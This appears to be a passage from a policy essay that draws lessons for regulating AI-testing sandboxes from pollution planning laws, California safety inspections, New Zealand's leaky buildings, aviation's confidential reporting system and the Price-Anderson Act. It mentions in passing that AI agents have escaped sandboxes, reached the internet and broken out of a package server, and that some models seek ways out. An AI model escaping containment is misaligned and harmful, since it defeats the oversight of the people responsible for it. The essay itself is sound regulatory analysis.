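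The best evidence that planning rules change behaviour comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing the risk, without requiring any particular reduction. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 factories to compare those inside and outside these programmes. Factories subject to the laws cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to create less pollution in the first place.

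These figures come from the factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a related study, argues that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. The states also chose to adopt these laws, so they may have differed from other states in ways that affected pollution. Even if the laws did reduce pollution, that would be only indirect evidence about rules for AI tests. A factory releases chemicals routinely and can save money by wasting less of them, whereas a sandbox escape is rare and mostly harms other people.

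### Evidence on inspections

California's workplace safety agency chose some high-risk workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not inspect. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The true effect on the number of injuries could plausibly be between about 2% and 18%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

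Levine (2012) compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial when he testified to Congress. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as only moderate. The inspecting agency had chosen workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited.

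The study supports combining inspections with penalties, but it cannot separate their effects because California's inspectors can both order repairs and propose fines. A 9.4% reduction would be disappointing for AI escapes, but inspections may prevent a larger share of escapes than of workplace injuries. An inspector who finds an open network connection can have it closed the same day, while many causes of injury, such as tiredness and haste, cannot be removed in one visit.

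### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand shows how a performance rule can fail when nobody measures the result in time. Its 1991 building law replaced many detailed requirements with general goals, such as keeping out moisture that could damage a building. Builders used the new freedom to put up houses with plaster-like cladding and little roof overhang, and many used untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding, could not drain away, and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of around NZ$11 billion.

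Peter May, an American political scientist, blamed the failure on weak accountability in a 2003 article subtitled *The Saga of Leaky Buildings*. The goals were broad, and councils and private certifiers approved designs without good evidence that the designs would meet them. Owners often discovered the damage years later, when the company that built the house had closed. Councils that had approved the work then paid much of the bill under joint and several liability.

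A rule that a test must have "no unauthorised effect" on outsiders could fail in the same way. Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden for months, like the rot behind the walls. A private evaluator with little money could also leave others to pay for the damage, as the builders did. But a regulator can test a sandbox much faster than a wall, so it can find out whether the design works without waiting for damage.

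### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began running the system. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

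Pilots who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as they:

- broke the rule by accident;
- reported the event within ten days;
- had no other violation in the previous five years.

The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

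Pilots and other aviation workers now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year. It is hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying has also become safer for other reasons. The reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how often a mistake happens. They are most useful for revealing problems that a single airline could not see.

AI developers have the same need, since four of them had incidents at Irregular. A confidential reporting system would have helped little there until someone noticed the open connection, but it could have collected reports of smaller problems, such as the misconfigurations Anthropic found that had harmed no outsider. It might also have given the OpenAI staff who saw agents on the internet in May another place to report it.

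Two features of aviation's system would need to change for AI. Its immunity mainly protects individuals, so it would suit an engineer who left a connection open, but regulators would still have to decide whether to fine the employer. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain, because a report about an unreleased model that broke out of a package server could point to a single developer, whereas a report about an unnamed airline could concern dozens of companies.

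### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them. The Act requires the operator of each large plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up certain legal defences, so victims need not prove negligence.

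The Price-Anderson Act makes money available quickly after a nuclear accident and spares victims from depending on one company's wealth. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the limit of their coverage. No American accident has needed money from the second layer of coverage, which commercial reactor operators would fund jointly.

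Price-Anderson's effect on safety is harder to judge. Its liability cap weakens an operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents, as Weil argues, but sharing the cost of accidents gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance, though they also feared that another accident would end public support for nuclear power. The government also licenses and inspects every plant, so Price-Anderson is better evidence for combining liability with rules than for replacing one with the other.

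A similar fund for AI would be much smaller than the nuclear one. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each contributed $166 million, they would raise about $1 billion. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion. A shared supplier could also cause several of them to have accidents at once, when each would need the others' money. A $1 billion fund could pay for ordinary intrusions but not for the catastrophes that make mandatory insurance attractive.

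### What transfers to AI testing

A laboratory can rely on a filter for decades because a virus does not change much and does not look for gaps. The strain that escaped from Pirbright dated from a 1967 outbreak. AI models gain new hacking skills within months, and some search for ways out. AI regulators can copy the idea of graded containment levels, but they cannot expect the barriers at any level to stay adequate for long.

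The speed of change affects penalties too. Courts took until 2009 to settle who could claim for the 2007 outbreak, and New Zealand builders had repeated the mistake behind the country's leaky buildings thousands of times before the problem was understood. An AI developer may have replaced a model several times before a court rules on the harm the model did. A regulator can fine a developer for a badly configured sandbox sooner, because it does not have to wait for harm or trace all its effects.

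Researchers could detect a 9.4% fall in injuries because they had hundreds of workplaces to compare, and Bennear had thousands of factories. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and escapes are rare, so nobody will be able to measure the effect of an AI rule that precisely. Regulators would have to rely more on staged escape attempts, which they can repeat as often as they like, and on detailed investigations of near misses.

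But with so few companies, close inspection is affordable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors permanently based at most nuclear power plants, and a government could do the same at each frontier developer for the price of a small team. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may grow too sympathetic to it, so the nuclear regulator limits how long they stay at one site. The inspectors' employer should also have no stake in the tests. AISI and CAISI run their own tests and depend on developers for access to models, so if they also became the inspectors, they would have a conflict of interest similar to Defra's at Pirbright.
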